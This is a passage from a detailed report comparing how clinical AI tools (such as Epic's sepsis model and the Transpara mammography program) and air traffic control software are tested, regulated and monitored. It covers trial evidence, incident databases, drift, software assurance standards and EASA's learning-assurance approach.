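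The 2026 study did not examine whether the alerts saved lives. A study of a different system, TREWS, provides some evidence that its alerts did. It included 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (2026) reports that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when staff confirmed an alert within three hours. The TREWS study did not randomly assign staff to respond quickly, so other differences between the patients may explain part of that gap.

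The first version has remained in use despite its poor results. Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 health care organisations still ran it, while 731 hospitals were using the second version.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence for an opaque clinical system comes from a randomised trial of Transpara, a program that reads mammograms. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers at four Swedish sites randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. They later excluded 19 women.

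In the MASAI trial, the AI program Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the cancers found and the workload in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) added the interval cancers in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear result and before the next screening, or within two years.

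| Result | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

AI-supported screening found 29 percent more cancers per woman screened, with 44 percent fewer readings. Specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups, so AI support did not noticeably increase false alarms.

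The result for interval cancers is weaker than some headlines suggested. The researchers set out to show that the rate with AI-supported screening was no more than 20 percent higher than with the standard method. It was 12 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher, which narrowly met the target. This does not establish that AI prevented any interval cancers, although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the 12 percent as a reduction.

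Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI-supported group, but only 11 fewer were diagnosed afterwards. If most of the extra cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, the later difference should have been much larger. Some would probably have been found at a later screening, in which case the program helped radiologists find them earlier. Others might never have harmed the patient. Doctors call the detection of such cancers overdiagnosis.

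The reported sensitivity, 80.5 percent against 73.8 percent, cannot be used to distinguish between these possibilities because every cancer found at screening counts as a success. Some details favour early detection. Most of the additional invasive cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes, and about half of the additional in situ cancers (those still confined to where they began) were high-grade. Later screening rounds should help settle the question, because the AI-supported group should have fewer cancers in the next round if the program mainly finds them early.

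The trial covered one country, one type of mammography machine and one version of one program, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. Radiologists quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2026) add that it covered only one round of screening. A radiologist read every mammogram, so the results do not show that the program could work alone.

This comparison did not require anyone to explain how Transpara calculates its scores. Random assignment made the two groups of women alike, so a shortcut that caused many missed cancers at these sites would have raised the number of interval cancers. But one that added only three or four would have been indistinguishable from chance variation, because there were only 82 interval cancers among about 53,000 women.

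### How many devices have outcome evidence

Few devices have had a trial on this scale. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials, 12 of which had posted results. Three of the trials had a main outcome that matters directly to patients, as co-author Lunde reported. Another 28 measured accuracy or similar substitutes. Of the 34 trials, 25 enrolled 500 people or fewer.

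The search probably missed some trials. The researchers took trial numbers from the FDA's public summaries of 510(k) applications. Makers write these summaries before the device goes on sale, so they would not include trials that began later or that the maker did not mention. The researchers also ran an automated search of a database of medical papers by device name and outcome, but abstracts do not always name the product.

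Abulibdeh and colleagues seem to have left out the Swedish trial, for example, although the FDA has cleared Transpara for sale and they cite an early paper from the trial. Their breakdown of the 34 trials includes none confined to a single country outside the United States. Including the Swedish trial might not have changed the figure of three, because its main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, not deaths. The figure of 34 may also be too high, since the researchers classed four of those trials as retrospective.

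The count of three is therefore best read as a minimum. A separate review, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), covers 691 devices that the FDA cleared up to 2023, and only six had a randomised trial in their reports. Neither count shows that the other devices are harmful or useless. A program that measures the volume of a heart chamber may need only an accuracy test, but the lack of outcome evidence matters more for software that changes which patients get treatment.

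### Why incident reports miss AI errors

Because there is so little evidence from trials, regulators depend on learning about problems after devices are sold. The FDA collects reports of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions in a database called MAUDE. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain events, while doctors and patients can report voluntarily.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 for a set of 823 AI devices in MAUDE, the FDA's database of medical device problems. Two products accounted for 594 of the reports, one that identifies microbes in laboratory samples and one that measures blood glucose. Their makers may be more diligent about reporting, and MAUDE does not record how often people use a device, so nobody can calculate error rates from the counts.

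The reports also lack basic facts. None gave the location of the event, 73 percent did not show whether the person reporting was a health professional, and 32 percent had no date. Two reports described deaths, and both attributed the death to something other than the device. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that device databases have no codes specific to AI, so researchers who want to study AI devices as a group have to search by product name and sort the results by hand.

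Better forms would not fully solve the problem, because MAUDE suits faults that someone can see, such as a cracked pump. If a network with 90 percent sensitivity misses a tumour, it may be working as its maker described. Without comparing many cases, the radiologist cannot tell whether the miss is one of the expected 10 percent or a sign that the network fails on one kind of scanner. The miss may also take years to be discovered, whereas radar recordings show at once when two aircraft have come too close.

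### Drift and local validation

A model can also become less accurate even if its software stays the same. Babic and colleagues distinguish two causes. In covariate shift, the patients change, for example when a hospital opens a cancer ward and starts admitting sicker people. In concept drift, the relationship between the inputs and the condition changes, for example if a new drug lowered patients' temperatures without curing their infections. Neither is a malfunction in the ordinary sense, so neither fits the FDA's form.

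The model can also cause drift. The 2026 sepsis study counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered both antibiotics and a laboratory culture. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, which can cause a doubtful case to be counted as sepsis and make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk and found that sepsis rates at the four sites had not changed after the new version arrived. That is some reassurance, but the old version had already been sending alerts there for years.

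Hospitals can look for both weak performance and drift by testing a model on their own patients. For a sepsis alarm, local validation might go as follows:

1. The hospital tries the model in shadow deployment, with the scores hidden from staff.
2. Doctors who have not seen the scores review the records and decide which patients had sepsis.
3. Analysts calculate the sensitivity and the share of right alerts at several thresholds.
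4. The hospital picks a threshold that gives staff a workload they can manage.
5. It repeats the test at intervals, and whenever the model, the laboratory equipment or the mix of patients changes.

The choice of threshold alone can justify this effort. To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases with the second version of Epic's model, Michigan would have to raise an alert at a score of 14 and Emory at 37, even though both sites had already adjusted the model to their own patients. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

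Wong and colleagues note that hospitals commonly install such tools without testing them locally. One obstacle is that small hospitals see few sepsis cases. Measuring a sensitivity of 60 percent to within five percentage points requires about 370 cases, or roughly 20,000 visits at MetroHealth's sepsis rate. MetroHealth has that many visits in about 11 weeks, but a hospital with 5,000 visits a year would need four years, by which time Epic might have replaced the model. Small hospitals could pool their results, although the pooled figure might hide a problem at one of them.

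Shadow deployment also becomes difficult once staff rely on a model. The four health systems in the 2026 study were using their alerts to care for patients, so they could not turn them off to compare the two versions fairly.

### Recalls

Recalls are the most visible sign that a device has gone wrong. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that makers had recalled 43 of 903 AI devices (about 5 percent) by August 2024, typically about 15 months after authorisation. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025, cited by Abulibdeh and colleagues) linked about 6 percent of 950 devices to recalls, nearly half of them within a year of clearance.

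Makers recalled 7.8 percent of the devices with no clinical performance study and 2.6 percent of those with one. This does not prove that testing prevents recalls, because the two groups also differ in other ways. The link became uncertain once Ren and colleagues accounted for other features. They estimated that devices whose records did not say whether a study existed had a recall rate 39 percent higher than devices with a study, but the plausible range ran from 16 percent lower to three and a half times as high.

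Many of the recalls may have had little to do with AI. Makers recalled 12.1 percent of products that combine software with hardware, compared with 2.1 percent of standalone software. The most common problem in reports on recalled devices was how people used them, which affected 12 devices. Problems with the software's operation affected 11, and wrong outputs affected 10.

Ren and colleagues searched the main public warning systems, MAUDE and the safety notices of 18 European countries, and found no earlier or later entry for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. They may have missed entries that used a different product name. A low recall rate is weak evidence that a device works well, because software that misses one type of tumour may never prompt a complaint.

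### Which failures inspection could have caught

Testing at a new hospital exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working there. The cues in the X-ray study were local, so testing on images from Indiana revealed the problem. The asthma pattern would probably have held at any hospital that gave asthma patients extra care, so testing on records from another such hospital would have seemed to confirm it.

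Zech and colleagues describe a similar risk with collapsed lungs. Doctors treat the condition with a chest tube, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs also show a tube, and a network may learn to detect the tube instead. It could score well at every hospital and still miss the condition in an emergency patient who has no tube yet. A heatmap might reveal the problem by highlighting the tube. Testers could also find it by using only X-rays taken before treatment, if someone had suspected that the tube was affecting the results.

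| Failure | Would inspecting the model have caught it? | Would testing have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma lowers predicted risk | Yes, in a readable model | Not on ordinary records; only on patients who had not received extra care |
| X-ray network uses hospital cues | Partly: heatmaps showed the metal token, but cues were spread across the image | Yes, at an outside hospital |
| Epic's first version follows doctors' actions | Probably: antibiotics were among its inputs | Yes, if testers ignored alerts that came after treatment |
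| Epic's first version misses 67 percent of cases | No | Yes, on local patients |
| The right alert threshold differs between hospitals | No | Yes, at each hospital |
| Staff use a device in the wrong way | No | Yes, by watching staff use it |

Anyone who read the inputs to the first version of Epic's sepsis model would have seen that it used antibiotics, and could have asked whether it was predicting sepsis or reflecting a doctor's existing suspicion of it. But they could not have worked out from the formula how many patients the model would miss in Michigan, because that also depends on the patients. A hospital needs that number to decide whether to switch the alarm on.

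Inspection also depends on someone recognising that a pattern is wrong. The asthma rule stood out because doctors already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. If a readable model linked an obscure blood marker to higher risk, a doctor could not tell from reading the model whether the marker was a new warning sign or reflected a quirk in how one hospital orders tests. Finding out would require data from other hospitals.

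## How is air traffic control software assured, and why do neural networks not fit?

The failures that matter most in air traffic control are too rare to count in advance, whereas a hospital can measure how often a sepsis alarm misses a case because new cases arrive every day. Air traffic service providers therefore rely mainly on showing how their software works, by tracing each requirement to the part of the program that meets it. They can't do this with a neural network, because nobody wrote a requirement for any of its parameters. Testing can make up for the lack of tracing when the tolerable failure rate is fairly high, but not when it is one failure in a billion hours.

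### Two legal frames

In the European Union, Regulation (EU) 2017/373 has governed air traffic service providers since January 2020. It covers changes to the "functional system", meaning the people, procedures and equipment that deliver the service. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes detailed methods for assessing such changes. The methods are not binding, and a provider can use another if its regulator approves.

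The provider notifies its regulator of each planned change, and the regulator decides whether to review the safety case. It must review the case if the possible consequences are severe and the safety argument is likely to be complex or unfamiliar to the provider. A first neural network for keeping aircraft apart would almost certainly require this review. Britain kept the regulation after leaving the EU, and its Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) requires approval before a provider changes its functional system, according to the CAA's *Change management and change notification process*.

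In the United States, the FAA's *Safety Management System Manual* (2026) gives the agency's air traffic staff five phases for handling a change: describe the system, identify the hazards, analyse the risk, assess it and treat it. Staff then set measurable safety targets and monitor the change after launch to see whether the remaining risk is as low as they predicted. A separate FAA office, the Air Traffic Safety Oversight Service, oversees this work.

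Neither frame bans opaque software. The difficulty comes from the evidence that each step needs.

### From proposal to operation

Suppose a provider wants to give controllers a tool that looks 20 minutes ahead and lists pairs of aircraft likely to lose separation. The controllers still decide what to do. The first version uses hand-written equations. Under EASA's *Annex IV to ED Decision 2017/001/R* (2017) and its later amendments, the change would go roughly like this:

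1. The provider works out the scope. It lists the parts it will change, then the parts those affect, and repeats the exercise until no new ones turn up. The scope includes the switchover itself. Training counts too, since controllers who have practised on the new tool may start to use the old display differently.
2. Trained staff identify the hazards, both from failure and from normal operation. The tool might miss a conflict, or it might list so many false ones that controllers stop reading the list.
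3. The provider sets safety criteria, which state how safe the changed service must be.
4. Analysts estimate how often each hazard would occur, trace the ways it could lead to an accident, and judge how bad the result would be. If the risk is too high, the provider adds protection or abandons the change.
5. Engineers turn the criteria into safety requirements for each part of the system and show that each part meets its own.
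6. The provider puts the argument and evidence into a safety case, which the regulator may review.
7. After launch, the provider monitors whether the assumptions in the safety case still hold.

Step 4 requires a way to rank harm and likelihood. EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental body that coordinates European air traffic, long used five severity classes, from accidents down to events with no immediate effect on safety. The FAA rates each hazard on a grid of severity, from minimal to catastrophic, and likelihood, from frequent to extremely improbable. Older European rules also set a safety objective for each hazard, the highest tolerable rate of occurrence. Regulation 2017/373 replaced these objectives with the broader safety criteria and lets each provider devise its own severity scheme.

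A criterion can use what EASA calls a proxy instead of an accident rate. The proxy must have a justifiable causal link to harm, but the provider does not have to quantify that link. In EASA's example, a control tower replaces paper flight strips, on which controllers note each flight's progress, with digital ones. Nobody can calculate how this would change the number of accidents. The provider can instead use cameras and eye-trackers in a simulator to measure how long controllers look down at the strips rather than out of the window, and require that this time does not rise significantly.

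The assurance method already accepts one kind of opaque component, the human controller. EASA's sample requirements for people concern performance, such as accuracy, response time and workload, while those for equipment cover the "complete behaviour" of whatever the change affects. A neural network may resemble a controller in that people can judge it only by its performance, but the rules treat it as equipment. A reasonable argument for this difference is that controllers make different mistakes from one another, whereas a flaw in a network is present at every workstation that uses it.

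### What rises with the assurance level

EASA's *AMC and GM to Part-ATS* (2019) tells providers to match the rigour of software checks to the worst credible effect of a failure, taking into account the other defences. If two software components can't be shown to be independent, both need the rigour required for the more critical one. EASA lists several industry standards providers can use, but warns against mixing provisions from different ones.

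The main standard written for ground systems is ED-109A, which the American body RTCA publishes as DO-278A. It has six assurance levels, from AL1, the strictest, to AL6, which sets no objectives. It adapts DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, which sets 26 objectives at the lowest level that has any and 71 at the highest. Someone other than the developer must check 2 of the 26 and 30 of the 71.

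| ED-109A level | How much of the code the tests must exercise |
|---|---|
| AL1 | Every condition, shown to change the outcome on its own |
| AL2 | Every decision, with each possible outcome |
| AL3 | Every statement |
| AL4 and AL5 | No set amount, but tests must still cover the software's main requirements |
| AL6 | None |

ED-153, the other standard written for air traffic services, was developed from EUROCONTROL's *Recommendations for A.N.S Software* (2005) and replaced it in 2009. It has four levels. The level depends on how severe the worst effect of a software failure would be and how likely that effect is once the software has failed. As with the medical software standard, nobody has to estimate how likely the failure itself is. ED-153 also covers how a provider buys, operates and maintains software.

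The checks are based on requirements at every level that uses them. EASA expects the provider to trace each software requirement to a system requirement or a written justification, and to show that the program contains no functions that could harm safety. All the evidence must come from a known version of the software. EASA also tells providers to include the regulator's right to audit suppliers in their contracts, so a supplier's trade secrets are not a reason to withhold evidence.

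### Where a neural network breaks the method

One requirement for the conflict tool might be that it lists any pair of aircraft whose predicted paths come within five nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. A programmer could meet it with a single line:

`if horizontal < 5 and vertical < 1000: list_pair()`

A reviewer can point to the requirement, the line of code and the tests for it. One test, with aircraft 4 miles and 800 feet apart, runs the whole statement and satisfies AL3. AL2 also needs a case where the tool gives no alert, such as 4 miles and 2,000 feet. AL1 needs a third case, such as 9 miles and 800 feet, to show that each condition can change the result on its own.

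Coverage measurements are most useful for finding code that no requirement calls for. Suppose a programmer added a line that hides all aircraft pairs below 3,000 feet, to suppress alerts at a test site, and forgot to remove it. No requirement mentions the line, so tests derived from the requirements may never run it. The coverage report would then show the line as unexecuted, and a reviewer would ask why it was there.

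Suppose the provider replaces the equations with a neural network trained on recorded flights. Its code multiplies the inputs by the parameters, adds up the results, sets negative totals to zero and passes the numbers to the next layer. The same few lines repeat for every layer, so a test with a single pair of aircraft can run every line. Replacing the trained parameters with random numbers would make the tool useless, but the coverage report could still be perfect. A harmful behavior learned from the data, such as ignoring pairs at low altitude, has no separate line of code that the report could show as unused.

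Traceability fails in a similar way. No parameter stands for "five nautical miles", and each may affect thousands of predictions. EASA's guidance allows tracing to stop at a component that engineers have verified in isolation, so the provider could treat the whole network as a single component and trace the requirement to that. But under the same guidance, components must be small and simple enough to verify.

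| What the assurance process needs | Hand-written rule | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed, known version | Yes | Yes, if the developers freeze the parameters |
| Predictable running time and memory use | Yes | Usually |
| Requirements for each part | Yes | Only for the network as a whole |
| Code coverage that reveals unwanted behaviour | Often | No |
| Grounds for assuming that untested cases behave like tested ones | The logic of the rule | Mostly the test results themselves |

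The last row causes the most trouble. An engineer who has read the rule knows that the only boundaries are at five miles and 1,000 feet, so a few tests on either side of each are enough. A network could have boundaries anywhere. If eight numbers describe a pair of aircraft and each can take 100 values, there are 10 million billion combinations. A computer that checked a million a second would need more than 300 years. (Researchers can prove some properties of small networks mathematically without trying every input.)

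System safety specialist Peter Ladkin explains in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (2024) that IEC 61508, a functional safety standard whose software part is on EASA's list, does not handle software whose internal workings nobody can analyse. He adds that statistical evaluation could in theory be used instead but remains controversial for safety software.

EASA's guidance allows one exception, for off-the-shelf products and other software that the usual process does not suit. A provider can use other means to give enough confidence in such software, and can limit the effect of failures through the system's architecture, service experience and monitoring. A provider could try to use this exception for a neural network, but would still have to say how much confidence is enough and where that confidence comes from. European regulators are also developing requirements specifically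 for machine learning.

### Testing alone

The simplest alternative is to run the software for a long time and count failures. If failures occur at random at a constant rate of *λ* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is *e*^(−*λT*). That chance is 5 percent when *λ* = 2.996/*T*, or about 3/*T*. After *T* hours without failure, a tester can therefore claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 3/*T*. The same rule, with cases in place of hours, gave the figure of 1.2 percent for 250 clean prescription renewals in Utah.

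| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | With one system | With 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

One failure during the test raises the bound to about 4.7/*T*, so the tester would need 4.7 billion hours for the last row. If engineers fix the fault, they have a new version and, strictly speaking, should restart the test.

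Two papers published in 1993 made this argument well known. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded that it was not feasible to measure the reliability of life-critical software by testing it. They also rejected the popular remedy of having separate teams write several versions that vote on the output, because different teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion about testing and found that other evidence, such as the quality of the development process, could add only limited confidence.

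A thousand computers, each running at a thousand times normal speed, could simulate three billion hours of traffic in about four months, but those hours would support a claim only about traffic like the simulated traffic. If the simulator never produces a situation that occurs in real airspace once in ten million hours, the test provides no evidence of how the software would handle it. NASA engineers relied heavily on simulation to check a neural network that helped to fly a modified F-15 fighter, one of Ladkin's examples. But they flew the aircraft with a pilot aboard over a nearly empty part of the Mojave Desert, where a failure could hurt few people on the ground.

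Conventional software needs far fewer test hours because the traditional development process gives engineers confidence in advance, which they may not have in a learned component. Bloomfield and Rushby show how a manufacturer can build on that confidence in stages. A new system might run for only 100,000 hours across all copies in its first year, and with strong prior assurance, 10,000 hours of failure-free testing could be enough to justify that use. Experience from the first year then helps justify the second, and so on.

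### Which functions carry such targets

The ground equipment that guides aircraft to land in thick fog is one of the few parts of air traffic control that must meet a one-in-a-billion failure limit by itself. International standards limit the chance of a false guidance signal to 0.5 in a billion per landing, because a crew that cannot see the runway has almost no time to notice an error.

The strictest numerical safety targets for separating aircraft apply to the whole service. International planners commonly require that the rules for spacing cruising aircraft cause no more than five fatal accidents per billion flight hours from loss of spacing in any one dimension, such as the vertical. EUROCONTROL's earlier target was at most 1.55 accidents per 100 million flight hours with a direct contribution from air traffic management. To show from operation alone that a learned controller met that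 target, a provider would need about 194 million flight hours without an accident, which would take 110 years at a centre with 200 aircraft in its airspace at all times.

Advisory tools can have much looser targets because other defences can still prevent a collision if a tool fails. In the example, suppose (with invented figures) that the tool fails to list one conflict in 1,000, controllers overlook one in 100 of those, and the separate short-term alarm fails to sound for one in 50 of the rest. All three would fail in one conflict in five million. Testers could support the tool's one-in-1,000 figure by running it on 3,000 varied conflicts with no misses, which is feasible even for a neural network.

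That calculation's weak point is its assumption that the defences are independent. If controllers come to trust the list and overlook one in five of the conflicts it leaves out, the combined failure rate becomes 20 times higher, even though the tool is as accurate as before. A provider would need to test controllers and the tool together, and repeat the test after months of use. For an advisory network, automation bias and an assurance process designed for software with traceable parts are bigger obstacles than the difficulty of showing that failures are rare enough.

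Flow planning has no accident target of this kind. A tool such as SMART makes thousands of forecasts that analysts can compare with what happened, so its developers can measure its error rate much as the makers of a medical device do.

Health care trials are far too small to support a claim that a disaster happens less than once in a billion hours of operation. The trial of IDx-DR used results from 819 people and could estimate sensitivity to within about five percentage points. The AI group in the Swedish mammography trial had 53,043 women. If none of them had suffered a particular type of disaster, the trial would have shown only that its rate was below about one in 17,700. If each screening counts as one hour of operation, a trial would have to be about 57,000 times larger to support the one-in-a-billion claim. The National Academies also note that medical imaging software commonly advises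 a practitioner who remains responsible for the patient, while many safety-critical fields call for proof before deployment that does not depend on a person stepping in.

### The failure of 28 August 2023

Readable, assured software also fails. On 28 August 2023, a public holiday in England, the system that processes flight plans for NATS, Britain's main air traffic service provider, shut down, disrupting more than 700,000 passengers.

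NATS published the cause in a preliminary report nine days later. An airline had filed a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris that crossed British airspace. The software received the route in two forms, the airline's short version and an expanded one that listed every waypoint, and had to extract the British section. It found the entry point, but the short version did not name the exit point, which the rules allow. The software then searched the short version for each waypoint that came after the exit in the expanded version.

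One of those waypoints was Deauville in France, code DVL. The short version did not include Deauville, but it did contain DVL, which is also the code for Devils Lake in North Dakota. The software now had a flight that left British airspace before entering it. Its designers had made it stop in such cases so that it could not pass bad data to controllers. The backup system took over, received the same plan, ran the same software and stopped as well. The sequence took less than 20 seconds.

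NATS had about four hours of flight data stored. Staff entered new plans by hand at up to 60 an hour, compared with several hundred an hour normally, and NATS restricted traffic to what controllers could handle safely. Aircraft stayed safely separated. The design worked as a safety measure, because the system stopped when it could not interpret its input, but it was unreliable, because one odd plan stopped the processing of all the others.

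The system entered service in 2018, under European rules that preceded Regulation 2017/373. EUROCONTROL's *ESARR 6* (2010) already called for providers to have a system for assuring software. Each step of the search worked as designed, but the designers had not provided for a duplicate code in that position, so tracing and coverage would not necessarily have revealed the fault. Bloomfield and Rushby think assumptions about a system's surroundings are often the most error-prone part of engineering. Code that correctly implements a wrong assumption can pass every check against its specification.

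The system had processed more than 15 million flight plans since 2018 without this failure, but that record did not rule it out either. By the 3/*T* rule, the record was compatible with a failure rate as high as one in five million plans, or about one failure every 20 months at that volume of traffic.

Because the code was readable, the investigators could explain the failure completely. They could follow the search step by step, identify the flight plan that had triggered the shutdown, reproduce the fault and rule out a cyberattack. NATS then filtered out plans with the same features until the manufacturer had changed the software, and engineers could check that the change dealt with every plan of that kind. With a neural network, the investigators could have replayed the plan and reproduced the error, but they would have had trouble determining which other plans would cause it.

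Readable code is useful only once someone who understands it examines it, and it did not make this recovery quick. The system returned to service about six hours after the shutdown, and an independent review for the CAA found that NATS had waited more than four hours before asking the manufacturer for help.

### How aviation finds its failures

Collisions are too rare to learn from alone, so aviation also collects reports of near misses and minor failures, which EASA calls precursor indicators. These events are common enough to show trends in how often the system comes close to a serious failure. Radar recordings reveal many of them automatically.

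Recordings do not show why a controller misheard a pilot or distrusted an alarm. The system depends on people to explain this by describing their own mistakes, which they are unlikely to do if they expect punishment. An American accident in 1974 showed the need to protect people who report mistakes. A TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Dulles, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to discipline pilots or controllers, began running a confidential reporting system for the whole industry.

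The FAA now has its own confidential reporting programme for controllers, the Air Traffic Safety Action Program, and a similar one for the technicians who maintain the equipment. The FAA combines the controllers' reports with those airlines collect from their crews, so analysts can see both sides of an event. In Europe, Regulation (EU) 376/2014 requires staff to report certain occurrences within 72 hours and protects them from punishment for honest mistakes, but not for wilful misconduct or gross negligence. People in aviation call this approach "just culture".

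These programmes have clear advantages over the FDA's database of device problems. Controllers usually know within minutes that something has gone wrong, and the recordings give the time, place and distances that device reports often lack. The FAA has also moved away from assessing only whether staff followed the rules and kept aircraft the required distance apart, because it found that compliant operations could still be risky.

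Collecting reports does not guarantee that anyone acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American accidents, found that before the crash the FAA already had records of 15,214 occasions in roughly three years when helicopters and aeroplanes had come close to each other near the airport. In 85 of them, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

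Reports would also be harder to use if the software involved were a neural network. When a near miss leads investigators to a faulty line of code, engineers can correct it, work out which other parts of the software it affects and retest those parts. To correct a neural network, they would usually add examples of the failure to the training data and retrain the network, which can change every parameter. Since the evidence has to come from a known version of the software, the old network's failure-free hours would be weak evidence about the new one.

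## What are aviation regulators asking of machine learning?

Aviation regulators accept that nobody can trace a neural network's parameters to written requirements. Instead, they want evidence about the data, the training and the behaviour of the finished model. EASA has worked out this approach in the most detail and calls it learning assurance. A network could pass without anyone being able to follow its calculation. For now, though, EASA will consider learned components only in less critical functions, and very little of this is law yet.

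### The European levels of AI

EASA classifies AI mainly by how much authority passes from people to the software. Concept Paper Issue 02, published in March 2024, defines three levels and splits each in two. EASA (2026) adds a Level 0 for software that processes information but neither interacts directly with an end user nor feeds into a decision. The climb-rate example in the table comes from an EASA use case, and the other examples are illustrations.

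| Level | Who decides and who acts | Air traffic example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The software has no part in any decision | Sorting old radar recordings by traffic pattern |
| 1A | The software supplies information; the controller decides and acts | Predicting how fast an aircraft will climb |
| 1B | The software offers options; the controller chooses and acts | Suggesting three headings that would resolve a conflict |
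| 2A | The software acts, and the controller can check every decision and override it | Sending the heading to the aircraft once the controller has picked it |
| 2B | The software makes some decisions itself; the controller monitors it and can stop any action | Handling routine climbs while the controller deals with conflicts, and swapping tasks as traffic builds |
| 3A | The software decides and acts; a person steps in when alerted | Separating all the aircraft in a sector, with one supervisor for several sectors |
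| 3B | The software decides and acts with nobody involved | The same, with no supervisor |

A system's level depends on its most independent function, even if staff seldom use that function. A developer who is unsure between two levels should assume the higher one. SMART, the FAA system that suggests routes and departure times for staff to review, would probably be Level 1B if it uses machine learning.

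The levels don't depend on how much time the user has to decide. A suggested heading is Level 1B whether it appears 10 minutes or 20 seconds before a conflict, although the controller has little chance to check it in 20 seconds. The FDA, by contrast, treats urgency as a reason to regulate medical advice more strictly. EASA deals with timing separately, in its guidance on human factors.

### Learning assurance, step by step

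Learning assurance is the planned work done to justify confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements and handle new data. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements going down one side and tests coming up the other. EASA adds a second V for data and training, which makes a W.

Issue 02 includes two air traffic use cases. The first predicts climb and descent rates. Climb rates suit machine learning because they depend partly on an aircraft's weight, which the control centre usually does not know. The second helps controllers space arriving aircraft by time instead of distance. In a strong headwind, aircraft take longer to cover a fixed distance, so spacing them by distance reduces the number of landings a runway can handle.

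Suppose a provider adds a network that predicts climb rates to the 20-minute conflict tool described earlier. The figures below are invented.

#### The operational design domain and the data

The provider first describes the conditions in which the whole tool will work, including the airspace, the weather and what happens when equipment fails. EASA calls this the operational domain. The provider must then define a more detailed operational design domain for the network, which might list 40 aircraft types, altitudes from 10,000 to 41,000 feet and a range of air temperatures. Some limits depend on others, since a temperature that is normal at 10,000 feet does not occur at 40,000.

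The provider also has to decide how the tool handles an aircraft outside this domain, such as a newly introduced type. The tool might switch to a standard performance table and notify the controller of the switch.

The data must cover the domain. With 40 aircraft types, 10 altitude bands and 5 temperature bands, there are 2,000 combinations. A million recorded climbs would average 500 per combination, but there might be none for a rare business jet on a very hot day. The provider can collect more data or remove that combination from the domain. If five more factors matter and each has 10 bands, the number of combinations rises to 200 million. A provider could not collect data for all of them, so it would have to argue that some factors have little effect or that the network behaves smoothly between the cases in its data.

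EASA also wants accurate data, correct labels and a record of where both came from. The data for the final test must be independent of the training data. A single climb produces many radar readings, and if developers split them between the training and test sets, the network will be tested on flights it was partly trained on. They should divide the data by flight, and perhaps by day, because flights on the same day share weather.

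#### Training and generalisation

Developers train the network before it enters service, record the data, software and settings they used, and then freeze the network. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, explains that a developer who wants to use the training process as evidence has to qualify the training tools. EASA prefers evidence about the frozen model. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer work for the aerospace companies Leonardo, Airbus and Collins.

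With these records, an engineer can trace a version of the network back to a particular training run and set of flights, but still cannot trace a parameter to a requirement.

The network then has to generalise, which means performing well on flights it was not trained on. EASA asks for a bound on how much worse it could do in service than in the test. One standard bound needs no knowledge of how the model works:

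true failure rate ≤ measured failure rate + √(ln(1/*δ*) / 2*n*)

Here *n* is the number of independent test flights and *δ* is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. Suppose a prediction fails if it misses the aircraft's altitude five minutes later by more than 1,000 feet. If the network fails on 200 of 10,000 test flights, its measured failure rate is 2 percent. With *δ* at 5 percent the second term is 1.2 percentage points, so the true rate is below 3.2 percent. (A calculation designed for counts of failures gives a tighter limit of about 2.3 percent.)

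This works for moderate failure rates, but ruling out very rare failures again takes an enormous number of tests. Other bounds use the training data and a measure of the model's complexity, but they are often too loose to be useful for large neural networks.

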